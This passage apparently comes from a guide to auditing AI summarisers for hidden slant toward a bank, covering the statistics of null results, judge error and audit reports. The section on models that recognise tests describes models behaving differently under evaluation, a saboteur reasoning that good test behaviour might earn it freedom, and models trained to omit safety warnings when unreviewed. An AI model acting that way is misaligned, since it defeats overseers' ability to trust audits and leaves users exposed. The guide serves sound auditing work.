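| Outputs, none of them slanted | Highest plausible true rate |
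|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 9.5% of a model's outputs were slanted, about one in twenty audits of 30 outputs would include no slanted ones. (The 11% limit given earlier for Lamerton and Roger's techniques comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.) For a chatbot that has a million conversations about banks a year, an upper limit of 1% still allows up to 10,000 slanted answers a year.

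The limit is higher if the outputs are correlated. If the 300 outputs are 15 summaries each of 20 articles, and the correlation within an article is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 58 independent outputs, and the limit is roughly 5%. The limit is also higher if the judge misses slanted outputs. A judge that catches a fifth of them, like the one in *Catching One in Five*, raises the limit for 300 independent outputs from 1% to 5%.

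Most importantly, the limit covers only the kinds of input the auditor tried. If 15 of the 300 requests come from pension funds, the true rate for pension funds could still be 18%. If none do, the audit provides no evidence about them.

To detect a slant in tone, the auditor has to compare rates, because even an unslanted model writes some positive summaries. The confidence interval then matters more than whether the difference is significant. Suppose 45% of 300 summaries are positive for one bank, compared with 43% of 300 for similar banks. The difference is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +10. An auditor could correctly report "no significant difference" even though the model might favor the bank by about 10 points.

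### Models that may recognise a test

These methods assume that the model behaves the same way in the audit as it does in use. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 and 2025 that leading models can behave differently during an evaluation. In Treutlein and colleagues' trial, one saboteur's written reasoning covered whether the situation was real or a test, and whether good behaviour in a test might earn it more freedom. The model still revealed that it was a saboteur, because nobody had trained it to hide this. Treutlein and colleagues say they have not yet tried models that notice the test and behave well until it is over.

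*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* tested a simple version of the problem. It trained five models to misbehave, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, only when the system prompt indicated that nobody reviewed the answers. It then tried ten standard ways of drawing out the behaviour, such as writing the start of the answer, and compared each model with a matching model that had not been trained to misbehave. Both showed signs of misbehaviour at about the same rate, but the limited further training described in the previous section did distinguish them.

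There is little evidence that a model would recognise a substitution test on a summariser. Each input is an ordinary article about one bank, and only comparing inputs reveals the test. Short templates and staged conversations are easier to recognise as tests. Anthropic has begun to measure how easily Petri's conversations can be distinguished from real use, and has tried giving the auditing agent real deployment resources to make the conversations more realistic.

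The auditor can use real documents, keep the product's own system prompt and spread the test inputs through normal traffic. If the developer will share logs, the auditor can also check whether outputs from ordinary use match the test's pattern. A model that is even-handed in the audit but favours a bank in the logs needs further investigation, although differences between the articles about each bank may also explain the result.

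### What the audit report should state

A reader can judge an audit only if its report describes what the auditor did in enough detail to show what the audit could have missed. This is what it might contain for the bank example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Names | One bank and 19 comparison banks of similar size and record, with the reason for choosing each and every form of the name used |
| Inputs | 1,000 English news articles, published after the model's training and summarised once under each condition |
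| Instruments and their error | A judge model that did not see the names, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on hand-checked outputs |
| Comparison models | The base model, and the numbers of known-slant and clean models that the audit flagged |
| Access | Inputs and outputs of both models, but no weights or training data |
| Smallest detectable slant | A change of about 10 points, with 80% power |
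| Tests run | Every name, rubric and threshold the auditor tried, including those that showed nothing |

The 10-point figure comes from the double comparison. With 1,000 outputs in each of its four groups, the comparison can detect a change of about 9 points in the share of outputs that the judge calls positive. The judge's errors shrink every true difference to 0.85 of its size (0.85 is the judge's Youden's *J*), so the true change has to be about 10 points to be detected.

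With these details, the auditor can state the limits of a null result: "In summaries of English news articles, we found no change in how the model treats this bank, and we would probably have detected a change of 10 points or more." If the auditor writes only "the model is unbiased", the claim also covers names, languages and uses that nobody tested.
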